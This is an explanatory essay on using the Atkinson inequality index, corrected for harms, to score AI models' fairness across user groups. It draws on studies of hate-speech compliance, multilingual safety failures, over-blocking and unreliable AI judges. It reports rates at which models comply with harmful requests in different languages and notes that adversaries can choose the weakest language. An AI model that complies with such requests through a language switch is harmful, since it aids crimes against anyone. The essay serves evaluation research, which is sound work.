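# Scoring a model's fairness by its harm rates across groups: the Atkinson index, inequality aversion and the worst-off group

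## The Atkinson index and the worst-off group

The Atkinson index is a measure of income inequality that the British economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. It condenses a list of incomes into one number between zero and one, where zero means that everyone has the same income. An analyst first chooses a parameter, the inequality aversion, which sets how much the lowest incomes count. Economists use the index mostly to compare countries. Yeo (2026) notes in *Equally-distributed-equivalent from an L-function viewpoint* that studies of health inequality increasingly use it too. A few researchers have applied it to software, to check whether a product or an AI model serves some users much worse than others.

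A company might test a chatbot on five groups of users, such as speakers of five languages, and calculate a harm rate for each group. A harm rate is the share of a group's interactions with the model that end in a defined harm or error. A group can be any set of users the testers choose to measure together, and the worst-off group is the one with the highest harm rate among those measured. Someone choosing between two chatbots would usually rather compare one fairness score for each than two lists of five harm rates.

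Simple fairness scores include the unweighted average of the groups' harm rates, the gap between the highest and lowest rates, and the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. The average can look good while one group does badly, and the gap and the ratio depend on only two groups, however many the testers measured. Atkinson's approach uses every group's rate and has an adjustable setting for how much the worst-off groups matter.

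### How the index works for incomes

Atkinson was unhappy with how economists measured inequality. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, trace the complaint to the economist Hugh Dalton, who objected in 1920 that his profession measured the spread of incomes the way physicists and biologists measured the spread of any physical quantity. Atkinson argued in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970) that every inequality measure already contains a view about which distributions are better, so the analyst should state that view openly. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own article.

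The views hidden in an inequality measure substantially affect its results. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship ranked twelve countries by income inequality around 1950, using four standard measures. Two of the measures, the coefficient of variation and the standard deviation of the logarithm of income, disagreed on 28 of the 66 pairs of countries. India ranked eleventh on one of the four measures and third on another.

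Atkinson's own procedure starts from an imaginary independent judge, as Creedy (2021) explains in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*. The judge assigns a value to each person's income and averages the values over everyone. This is the welfare function. For an income y, the value is

w(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

or the logarithm of y when ε equals 1. The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for inequality aversion. When ε is above zero the curve flattens as income rises, which means that an extra dollar adds less value when it goes to a richer person. (For ε above 1 the values are negative. This looks odd but does no harm, since the judge only compares them.)

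The size of ε sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. Suppose one person earns twice as much as another, and the judge can take a dollar from the richer one, but some of it is lost before it reaches the poorer one. Creedy calculates that the judge would accept a loss of up to 50 cents with ε at 1, but only 13 cents with ε at 0.2. By the same formula, the judge would accept a loss of up to 75 cents with ε at 2. With ε at zero, the judge accepts no loss, because a dollar has the same value whoever receives it.

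Atkinson chose this curve because he wanted a measure that stays the same when every income rises by the same proportion, as when everyone's pay doubles or the units switch from dollars to cents. A welfare function that adds up separate values for separate people must take the power form above to meet this requirement. Not everyone accepts the requirement. Schwartz and Winship point out that Dalton thought equal proportional increases made a distribution more unequal.

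The next step is to turn the judge's verdict back into money. The equally distributed equivalent is the income which, if everyone had it, the judge would consider exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. For n people it is

equivalent = [ (y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

This formula is a power mean. At ε = 0 it is the ordinary average. At ε = 1 it would require division by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it. At ε = 2 the formula gives the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal.

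Atkinson's index then compares the equivalent with the plain average:

A = 1 − equivalent / mean

The result is the share of total income that the judge would give up for perfect equality. If A is 0.2, the judge would be just as satisfied with 80% of the total, split equally.

*Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency* (Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan, 2017), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, uses the example of two families, one with $45,000 a year and one with $5,000. Their mean income is $25,000. With ε at 0.5, the equivalent is $20,000, so A is 0.2. The table below covers the same two families over a wider range of ε.

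| Inequality aversion (ε) | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | 0 |
| 1 | $15,000 | 0.40 |
| 2 | $9,000 | 0.64 |
| infinity | $5,000 | 0.80 |

The incomes are the same in every row, and only ε, the judge's aversion to inequality, changes. At ε = 0 the judge would give up none of the total income for equality, while at ε = 2 the judge would give up almost two-thirds of it.

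The last row needs some explanation. When ε is large, the formula raises each income to a large negative power, and the smallest income then produces by far the largest term in the sum. At ε = 10 the equivalent has already fallen to about $5,400. As ε grows without bound, everything except the smallest income drops out, the equivalent becomes that smallest income, and the index becomes

A = 1 − minimum / mean

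which here is 1 − 5,000/25,000, or 0.80. Very low incomes start to dominate well before infinity, though. If one person has no income at all, the equivalent is zero and the index is 1 for every ε from 1 upwards, no matter how well the others live.

Economists call the limit Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* permits inequalities only if they improve the position of the worst off. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) calls this the maximin principle because it maximizes the minimum level of welfare. He describes concern with the worst possible outcome as an extreme form of risk aversion.

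Strictly, the Rawlsian quantity is the equivalent, not the index, and the two can rank the same pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose the rich family's income rises from $45,000 to $100,000 and the poor family's from $5,000 to $6,000. The equivalent at infinite aversion rises from $5,000 to $6,000, so a follower of Rawls should approve. The index gets worse, from 0.80 to 0.89, because the poor family now has a smaller share of a much larger total. Schwartz and Winship note that the index at infinite ε ranks distributions by the share that the poorest individual holds. A rating that uses the index therefore measures only inequality, while one that uses the equivalent, which equals the mean times (1 − A), also measures the general level.

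### The transfer principle

Most economists would want any inequality measure to fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one, provided the gift is not so large that they swap places. This basic requirement is called the transfer principle, or the Pigou–Dalton principle, after Dalton and the economist Arthur Pigou.

Atkinson's index passes this test for any finite ε above zero. If the rich family gives $10,000 to the poor one, they have $35,000 and $15,000, and the mean is still $25,000. With ε at 2, the equivalent rises from $9,000 to $21,000 and the index falls from 0.64 to 0.16. The size of the drop depends on ε. At ε = 0 the index is always zero, so no transfer changes it. At infinite ε the index falls only when the money reaches the poorest person, so a transfer from a millionaire to the second-poorest person leaves it unchanged.

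Some respectable measures violate this principle. Schwartz and Winship imagine ten people, nine with one dollar each and one with a million. If the millionaire gives half the fortune to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithm of income rises from 1.8 to 2.28, so by that measure the gift increases inequality. Some people also doubt the principle itself. Creedy notes that a transfer from the richest person to the next richest counts as an improvement, although some people would say that it just moves two people at the top further away from everyone else.

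The transfer principle can be used to test a fairness score, even though harm can't literally be moved from one group of chatbot users to another. Suppose two models have the same average harm rate, but the second has a lower rate for a badly served group and a rate higher by the same amount for a well-served group. If the badly served group still has the higher harm rate of the two, a score meant to account for inequality should prefer the second model.

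### When the choice of ε changes the ranking

For some comparisons, the choice of ε doesn't affect the ranking. If the poorest tenth of country X has at least as large a share of national income as the poorest tenth of country Y, and the same is true of every other fraction counted from the bottom, then the Atkinson index never rates X as more unequal than Y at any value of ε. Economists check this condition by plotting each country's cumulative income shares as a Lorenz curve and seeing whether the curves cross.

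Unfortunately, Lorenz curves usually cross. They did in 50 of Schwartz and Winship's 66 pairs of countries, including the United States and India. In the 1950 data, the poorest fifth of Indians had 7.8% of the national income, against 4.8% for the poorest fifth of Americans. But the richest twentieth of Indians had 33.5%, against 20.4% in the United States. India was therefore less unequal at the bottom and more unequal at the top. At ε = 1 the index is 0.24 for the United States and 0.30 for India, so India looks more unequal. At ε = 4 it is 0.61 for the United States and 0.48 for India, so the United States looks more unequal. The ranking reverses at an ε of about 1.75.

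The equivalent, which also reflects the general level of income, shows similar reversals. Using data for 2015, Gaspar and colleagues put mean income per person at $4,366 in South Africa and $2,835 in Albania. With ε at 0.5, South Africa's equivalent is still slightly higher, at $2,848 against $2,646. With ε at 2, Albania's is higher, at $2,151 against $931. Of their 139 countries, 18 fell two or more places when ranked by the equivalent with ε at 0.2 instead of by mean income, and 71 did with ε at 2.

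These large effects come from a parameter, ε, that most readers of a league table would never notice. Atkinson would probably have regarded them as the reason for having the parameter, since it makes explicit a disagreement that already existed between judges. But a published score is hard to interpret without the value of ε.

### From incomes to harm rates

When the Atkinson index moved from national incomes to software, it was first applied to quantities that behave much like income. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) applies it to A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Each user's "income" is a metric such as the number of sessions, page views or job applications, and the company sets ε to reflect its own view of inequality. The index suits a growing company because it does not change merely because the number of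 users grows. *From Efficiency to Equity* (2024) measures how evenly performance is spread across users in AI models that learn people's preferences. It uses the Atkinson index alongside the Gini coefficient (the most common inequality measure in public debate) and the largest difference in performance between any two users.

In both cases the unit is the individual user. A fairness rating based on harm rates replaces Atkinson's individuals with groups, and their incomes with the groups' harm rates. Because people want more income but less harm, the unaltered formula would treat the group with the most harm as the richest. Harms therefore need a corrected version, which *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) develops under the name "malfare".

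The running example uses three imaginary models, each with five groups of users. All groups have equal weight, whatever their size. The figures are harm rates in percent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 |

Group 5 is the worst-off group under Model A. All five groups tie under Model B, and groups 3, 4 and 5 tie for worst-off under Model C. No group does worse under Model C than under Model A, and groups 1 and 5 do better. People disagree about whether Model A or Model B is fairer, and the choice of score determines which is rated fairer.

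## Measuring a harm rate for each group

The harm rates for Models A, B and C were given, but in practice a tester has to measure them. The tester must first decide what counts as harm, who suffers it, how to divide people into groups, which prompts to send the model and who judges the responses. Any of these choices can change which group appears worst-off, and no index calculated from the resulting rates can correct a bad choice.

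People who build fairness tests for generative AI often skip these decisions and go straight to a metric, as Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, complain. They want testers to settle three things beforehand. One is the harm or benefit at stake. Another is the set of "morally arbitrary" differences between people, such as race or writing style, which should not affect it. The last is the set of "morally decisive" differences, which may. Their condition for fairness is

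F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of the harm or benefit b, d is a person's level on the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two sets of arbitrary ones. In words, people who match on what matters should face the same chances of harm.

Their examples of possible decisive factors include literacy and paying for a subscription. Suppose a company gives paying users a better model, and few speakers of one language pay. That language group will have a higher harm rate even if each model treats all languages alike. A tester who thinks payment justifies the difference would compare payers only with payers, while one who thinks nobody should get dangerous advice for being poor would leave the raw gap in the score.

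### Three quantities under one name

A published "safety rate" can refer to any of three quantities, and they have different victims.

| Quantity | What goes wrong | Who is harmed | What separates the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the user | Wrong or dangerous advice, or an unfair assessment | The person dealing with the model | Who the user is |
| Harm about a group | Hostile content | The people the content describes | Whom the content describes |
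| Compliance with harmful requests | Help with a crime or an attack | Anyone the crime reaches | The language of the request |

Read plainly, the phrase "a group's interactions with a model" covers only harm to the user. But hostile content about disabled people can hurt them even if none of them has ever used the model that wrote it.

### Harm to the user

A model can treat some users worse than others for the same input. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study of AI models that assess people's speech in interviews and tests. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British ones, although all the speakers read out identical text, so the content of their answers can't explain the difference. To get a harm rate from such scores, a tester would still need a cut-off, such as the score at which an employer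 rejects a candidate.

Whether a tester finds a gap between groups can depend on which harm they measure. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares the advice that speech models give to people with different accents. When a judge chose the more helpful of two responses, the responses to Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. But 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness ended in a tie, so a tester who measured only rudeness would have found almost no gap. The result also depended on how the judge compared responses. When the judge picked the best and worst response from a larger set, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English.

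The same response can also harm one group more than others. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked people with professional experience in these fields to invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might face low income, heavy debt, chronic illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated each response for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a client's profile provided.

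The rating for highly vulnerable clients fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge could see the client's profile. For clients of medium vulnerability, it fell by about one point on health questions and hardly at all on financial ones. For the least vulnerable clients, the rating given without the profile was, if anything, too harsh.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get better advice if they mentioned their circumstances, by adding up to five facts about the client to the prompt. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The study is exploratory, and nobody compared the judge's ratings with those of human experts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. But there was a drop for all three models and both subjects. This makes sense, since advice to put savings into a risky investment does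 more damage to someone with no other money. A tester who judges responses without knowing who received them will miss this kind of harm, however many responses they collect.

### Hostile content about a group

To measure harm about a group, the tester asks the model for hateful content about different groups and counts how often it complies. The largest recent test of this type is *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026). It used 43,961 prompts aimed at 16 minority groups, with 13 groups covered in English and nine in Portuguese, and about 2,000 prompts for each group in each language. Running them on 14 models gave 615,454 responses. Because every group faced the same mix of prompt types, differences in the results should reflect the group and not the phrasing of the requests.

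The share of prompts that a single model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the target group. The study's conference abstract, *The Selective Safety Trap*, gives a lower maximum of 33%. Models protected Black people best and disabled people worst. Qwen-3 32B, one of the larger models, resisted 31% of the prompts about Black people but only 7% and 8% of those about people with mental and physical disabilities, respectively. Its harm rates for these groups were therefore 69%, 93% and 92%. The order of the groups was broadly similar in Portuguese, but the differences were about half as large.

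The smallest Qwen model tested treated the groups much more equally, because it resisted only 2% of the prompts overall. Qwen-3 32B resisted 16%, but the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points, since protection improved far more for Black people than for disabled people. Brito and colleagues think that models memorize protections for groups that feature prominently in American debates. That is plausible, but they did not test what causes the models' behaviour. Most of their 14 models are small, and none is a current flagship.

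These are rates per hostile request, under prompts designed to make the model fail, so they don't measure how much hateful content about each group a model would produce in ordinary use, which also depends on how often people ask for it. If ten times as many people request abuse of one group as of another, the model could produce more abuse of the first group in total despite a lower harm rate.

### Help with harmful requests

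Many multilingual safety tests compare how often a model helps with harmful requests, such as ones about theft or weapons, across languages. Researchers usually expect the worst results in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for models to learn from. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites a 2023 experiment in which harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Mustafa and Wu cite a smaller difference on another benchmark, where safety falls from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili.

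Such figures measure how often a model complies with harmful requests in each language, not how often speakers of that language are harmed. The person who asks for help with a crime is not its victim, and the victims may not speak the language of the request. Criminals can also choose the language. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili, an English-speaking criminal has a good reason to ask in Swahili. The model's compliance rate for that person is then closer to 20%, wherever the victims live.

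The highest rate matters here because an adversary will look for the language in which the model is easiest to misuse. This is a security argument, which even someone who cares nothing about inequality should accept, and it gives no reason to think that the model treats Swahili speakers badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief, calls for wider language coverage on these grounds. It deals with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which can hurt people anywhere. Security and fairness overlap when the victims speak the language of the request, as with scam messages written in Swahili for Swahili speakers. A fairness rating could count those requests and leave the rest to a security test.

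The expectation about low-resource languages is also wrong for some models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for the randomness of its responses. They ran 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages, which gave 1.9 million responses. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. Grok models complied with 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Many GPT models did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as expected.

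A failure to understand the question doesn't explain why Grok looked safe in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found such failures in only 2.2% of responses, far too few to account for the difference. When they repeated the test with a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English.

The 22 configurations come from only three families of models (all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones), so they are weaker evidence than 22 separate findings would be. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was also only about 3%. The second set of prompts produced a different 22, with eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones, so the worst language depends on the prompts as well as the model. Still, a tester who assumed that low-resource languages were the worst and tested only those would have missed Grok's highest failure rate. For harms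 with real worst-off groups, testers likewise have to measure which group does worst for each model.

### Over-blocking

A model that refuses every request helps no criminals, but it also blocks harmless requests. Refusing or removing harmless content is called over-blocking, and it affects some groups more than others. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite earlier research in which an automated classifier could be up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Speakers of that dialect may have harmless posts removed because of how they talk.

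Tests that contain only harmful prompts can't detect over-blocking, and may reward it. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they had no harmless prompts for comparison, so a model might get a good result for Black people partly by refusing anything that mentions them. Some supposedly harmful prompts are also harmless. In the set that Zhang and colleagues used, an AI rater judged 45 of the 315 prompts to be benign or mostly harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details, and a model that refuses to answer it is scored as safe.

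Sabadin and colleagues measured both errors for five moderation systems in eleven languages. The harmful cases were hateful statements without slurs or other obvious vocabulary. The harmless cases looked hateful but weren't, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The table has results for a list of banned keywords and two "guard models" (AI models that screen messages). Hindi appears in Latin script, as people often write it online.

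| System | Error (% of cases) | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Harmless flagged | 52.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| | Hate missed | 60.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | Harmless flagged | 41.3 | 43.4 | 22.7 |
| | Hate missed | 15.0 | 49.7 | 72.1 |
| PolyGuard | Harmless flagged | 60.7 | 69.0 | 56.7 |
| | Hate missed | 0.7 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

Judged by harmless cases alone, all three systems serve Hindi speakers best. The keyword list never flags harmless Hindi cases because its Hindi entries are in a different script and match nothing, so it also catches none of the hate in Hindi. PolyGuard flags more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

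The sum of the two errors depends on how much of the content is hateful, so adding them together doesn't solve the problem. If half the cases are hateful, the small Qwen3Guard makes errors on 28% of English cases and 47% of Hindi ones. If only 5% are hateful, it makes errors on 40% of English cases and 25% of Hindi ones, and English speakers become the worse-off group. The order switches when about a quarter of the cases are hateful. A tester can score each error separately, or combine them with stated weights that reflect how bad each one is. In a single unexplained "error rate", the weights depend on the mix of test cases instead.

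The test cases were deliberately hard, so the table doesn't measure the share of ordinary messages that these systems block. The guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells harm-detection systems of the kind they favour, but they didn't test its products, and their argument for reporting both errors is based on openly available systems and test cases.

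### Choosing the groups

A tester can lower the highest harm rate without changing the model by merging groups. Suppose groups 4 and 5 of Model A, with harm rates of 3% and 10%, have equal numbers of interactions. Merging them lowers the highest rate from 10% to 6.5%, the rate of the combined group. Merging can never raise the highest rate, because a merged group's rate lies between those of its parts, and for the same reason splitting a group can never lower it. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to prefer broad groups. But if groups are very narrow, a few unlucky responses can make a small group's harm rate look very high.

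Real tests define groups differently. Brito and colleagues separate mental from physical disability in English but use a single disability category in Portuguese. In both languages they count Black people and women as two groups, so they have no figure for Black women. For the Hindi speakers in the moderation test, the script probably mattered as much as the language.

Grouping people in the most natural way, such as by language, may also obscure who is at greatest risk. Every language has highly vulnerable speakers, like those Kempermann and colleagues found to be at greater risk from ordinary advice. A model could have the same harm rate in all five languages of a test and still endanger the poor and the sick in each of them. It would look perfectly equal when users are grouped by language and very unequal when they are grouped by vulnerability, at any level of inequality aversion.

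If nobody tests a group, it cannot be identified as the worst-off group. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

### Prompts and translation

To compare languages fairly, testers want to ask the same questions in each, and it is cheap to write them in English and translate them. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the speakers found notable faults in about 11%. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a judge who expects a refusal may count the response as a failure, which inflates that language's harm rate.

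Such faults probably don't explain most of the differences between languages. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much harder each prompt was to handle safely in each language than its English version would suggest. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in these estimates. But the bad translations were concentrated among the most extreme prompts, so they could matter in a test with few prompts per language.

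Translation can also hide a gap. Brito and colleagues started from hate speech written in each language, because hateful meaning often disappears in translation. For example, "watermelon" can be a racist insult in American English but not in Portuguese. A model that repeats the translated insult has produced a harmless remark about fruit, and the test doesn't measure how the model handles the insults that Brazilians use. Even a well-translated prompt can be a poor fit for the culture. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, native speakers found a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, in 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme results.

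Some newer tests try to separate language from culture. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pairs literal translations with locally adapted prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. *LinguaSafe* (2025) combines translated, adapted and native text in 12 languages. Native text is closer to what users write, but the questions differ between languages, so one group's questions may be harder. A careful tester would use both translated and native text and check whether the same group comes out worst.

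### Judges

Nobody can read 1.9 million responses, so testers use an AI model as the judge and check a sample by hand. If h is the true harm rate, the judge catches a share s of the harmful responses, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, then

measured rate = s·h + f·(1 − h)

The table applies this to three imaginary languages.

| | True harm rate | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Measured harm rate |
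|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language X | 10% | 95% | 1% | 10.4% |
| Language Y | 15% | 60% | 1% | 9.9% |
| Language Z | 10% | 95% | 8% | 16.7% |

Language Y has the most harm but looks the safest because the judge misses so much of it. Languages X and Z have equal harm, but Z looks far worse. False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones produces more false alarms than real detections.

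The accuracy of AI judges seems to vary by language. Brito and colleagues used a panel of three AI judges, which matched human labels 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese. That difference is too small to explain their results, but Portuguese is a well-resourced language, and the gap could be larger for languages with fewer resources. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares one model's judgments of English and Hindi responses. The model often failed to detect that a response lacked a necessary warning, and its detection rate differed between the two languages. It also applied criteria such as cultural sensitivity inconsistently.

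Many studies don't report enough to reveal such problems. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds studies that report a single reliability figure for the judge across all languages, and at least one that takes its figure from an English benchmark. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, humans checked 5% of the judgments. Agreement was about 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That figure covers all the languages together, so the judge could still be unreliable in some of them.

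If a tester knows s and f for a language, they can correct the error with h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f), which gives the true 15% for Language Y. But to estimate s and f, the tester needs people who can read the language to label enough responses, and this is hardest to arrange for the languages where the judge is most likely to be weak. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers for three of their ten languages and relied on Google Translate for others.

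Human judges disagree as well. When native speakers labelled the test cases that Sabadin and colleagues later used, the French annotators marked 55% of the supposedly harmless cases as hateful. Three of the five moderation systems matched or beat individual French annotators at telling hateful cases from harmless ones, which they almost never did in other languages. This happened because the annotators and the test's designers disagreed about what counts as hate, not because the systems were unusually good at French. The measured harm rate for French speakers therefore depends on whose definition the tester adopts.

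## Adapting an income index to harms

Atkinson's formula gives the most weight to the lowest values. If a tester puts each group's harm rate into it in place of incomes, the fairness score therefore depends most on the groups that the model serves best, because they have the lowest harm rates.

Raising ε therefore makes the score depend more and more on the best-served group, and at infinite ε the index becomes

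A = 1 − lowest harm rate / average harm rate

The table gives this uncorrected index for two models from the running example. Model A has harm rates of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 10%, and Model C has 0.5, 2, 3, 3 and 3%.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| infinity | 0.50 | 0.78 |

When ε is about 1.3 or higher, Model C scores worse than Model A, although no group has a higher harm rate under Model C. This happens because group 1's harm rate under Model C is only 0.5%. At ε = 2, a small change in that group's rate affects the equivalent 36 times as much as the same change for a group at 3%. Someone who raises ε out of concern for badly served groups therefore penalizes Model C for serving one group very well.

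When ε is 1 or higher, a harm rate of zero for one group pushes the Atkinson index to 1, just as a single zero income does. A company that eliminated harm for one group and changed nothing else would therefore get the worst possible score.

Switching from the index to the equivalent doesn't help, because the uncorrected equivalent favours inequality when it is applied to harms. If one model has harm rates of 1% and 9% for two groups, and another has 5% for both, their uncorrected equivalents at ε = 2 are 1.8% and 5%. Since less harm is better, the unequal model gets the much better score, and a higher ε widens the gap.

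The mistake is easy to miss because the uncorrected index still satisfies the transfer principle and measures how spread out the rates are. The ranking can also look sensible at low values of ε, as it does for Models A and C at ε = 1.

### The dispute over pollution risks

Health researchers faced this problem years before AI researchers did. U.S. federal agencies were under orders to address pollution that fell disproportionately on poor and minority communities, but they had no agreed way to measure the inequality. In *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann (2006) identified 19 candidate measures, examined the most promising ones and recommended the Atkinson index for health risks.

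They had good reasons for choosing the Atkinson index. It satisfies the transfer principle, and an analyst can use it to separate inequality within groups from inequality between them. The adjustable ε also lets the analyst show results for a range of views about inequality instead of imposing one. But they rejected a rival measure, the variance of logarithms, partly because it gives more weight to changes at the low end of the risk distribution, and the Atkinson index does the same when risks replace incomes.

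The effect is visible in Levy and colleagues' worked example, which has ten areas with 100 people each and pollution levels from 1 to 10. Some people are twice as sensitive to pollution as others. At ε = 10 the index is 0.85, almost entirely because of the 100 people in the cleanest area, who contribute 99.8% of the sum inside the formula. Halving the pollution in area 9, the second dirtiest, lowers the index to 0.84. Halving it in area 1, the cleanest, as well raises the index to 0.92, although this change only makes people safer. Levy and colleagues noticed one symptom of the problem and left out policies that would remove all the pollution from an area, because a zero causes errors in the index when ε is above 1.

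Fann, Roman and colleagues (2011), a team that included Levy, took up the recommendation in *Maximizing Health Benefits and Minimizing Inequality*, using the index to compare two air pollution strategies for Detroit. The newer strategy roughly doubled the health benefits and cost less than 20% more. They also found that it left less inequality in the risks of death and of hospitalization for asthma. However, Sheriff and Maguire (2020) report in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice* that Fann and colleagues knew the index gives more weight to people at low risk. The conclusion about Detroit may well be right anyway, since the newer strategy improved the air more for the people most at risk, which is better evidence than the index.

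In the same year, Maguire and Sheriff (2011), two economists at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, described the reversal in general terms. In *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis*, they warned that the Atkinson index puts the most weight on the best-off people when the quantity is a "bad", such as pollution. At the time, they thought only the little-used Kolm–Pollak index was suitable for bads.

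*Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks* (Cox, 2012) goes further and argues against the whole approach. Cox considers it neither logically coherent nor necessarily ethically desirable, and Sheriff and Maguire summarize his verdict as "fatally flawed". He objects that the index depends only on ratios, so death risks of 0.02% and 0.1% get the same inequality score as risks of 20% and 100%. He also objects that the ranking of policies can change depending on whether the analyst counts deaths or survivors. Finally, he wants comparisons of risk to consider how risks change over time and across generations, which no formula for a single list of rates can do.

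Sheriff and Maguire accept some of these criticisms but not the conclusion. The direction of the index is easy to correct, and their working paper *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (2013) had already corrected it. The objections about ratios and about deaths and survivors are harder to answer because they also apply to the corrected Atkinson formula.

### The corrected formula

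Atkinson's imaginary judge values incomes on a curve that flattens. For harm, the judge needs a curve that gets steeper, so that an extra percentage point matters more for a group that already suffers a lot. A simple curve of this kind is

badness of a harm rate h = h^p, with p at least 1

The judge averages the badness over all groups and then takes the p-th root, which turns the result back into a harm rate:

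equivalent harm rate = (w₁·h₁^p + … + wₙ·hₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the groups' harm rates, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. In the running example, each of the five groups has a weight of 1/5. The harm exponent is p, which Sheriff and Maguire write as 1 − β, where β is zero or negative, so β = −1 corresponds to p = 2. The formula is Atkinson's with a negative ε, which he did not use because it would reward income inequality.

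Sheriff and Maguire justify the formula with a thought experiment. Someone has to choose between two distributions of harm, knowing they will be assigned a place in the chosen one at random, with every place equally likely. A cautious person would accept a somewhat higher average harm rate to avoid the chance of a very high one. The equivalent harm rate is the certain rate this person would consider exactly as bad as a random place in the distribution.

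The table has the equivalent harm rates for the three models, including Model B, which has a harm rate of 5% for every group.

| Harm exponent (p) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 5.00% | 2.30% |
| 2 | 5.02% | 5.00% | 2.50% |
| 4 | 6.72% | 5.00% | 2.68% |
| infinity | 10.00% | 5.00% | 3.00% |

At p = 1 the equivalent is the average harm rate, and as p grows it approaches the rate of the worst-off group. Model C now beats Model A in every row. This must happen whenever no group does worse under one model than under another, because raising a harm rate never lowers the equivalent. The ranking of Models A and B reverses at about p = 1.98. Model A scores better below that value because its average is lower, and Model B scores better above it because Model A's 10% rate for group 5 gets more weight.

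There is also a corrected inequality index:

index = equivalent harm rate / average harm rate − 1

For Model A at p = 2, the index is about 0.25, so the judge would accept an average harm rate 25% higher if every group had the same rate. For Model C it is 0.09. As p grows without bound, the values approach 1.5 and 0.30, so Model A is again the more unequal. The index can still be calculated when a group has no harm. Unlike Atkinson's original index, it can be greater than 1. If only one of five equally weighted groups suffers any harm, its limit is 4, and with ten groups the limit would be 9. Testers therefore shouldn't compare index values from tests with different numbers of groups.

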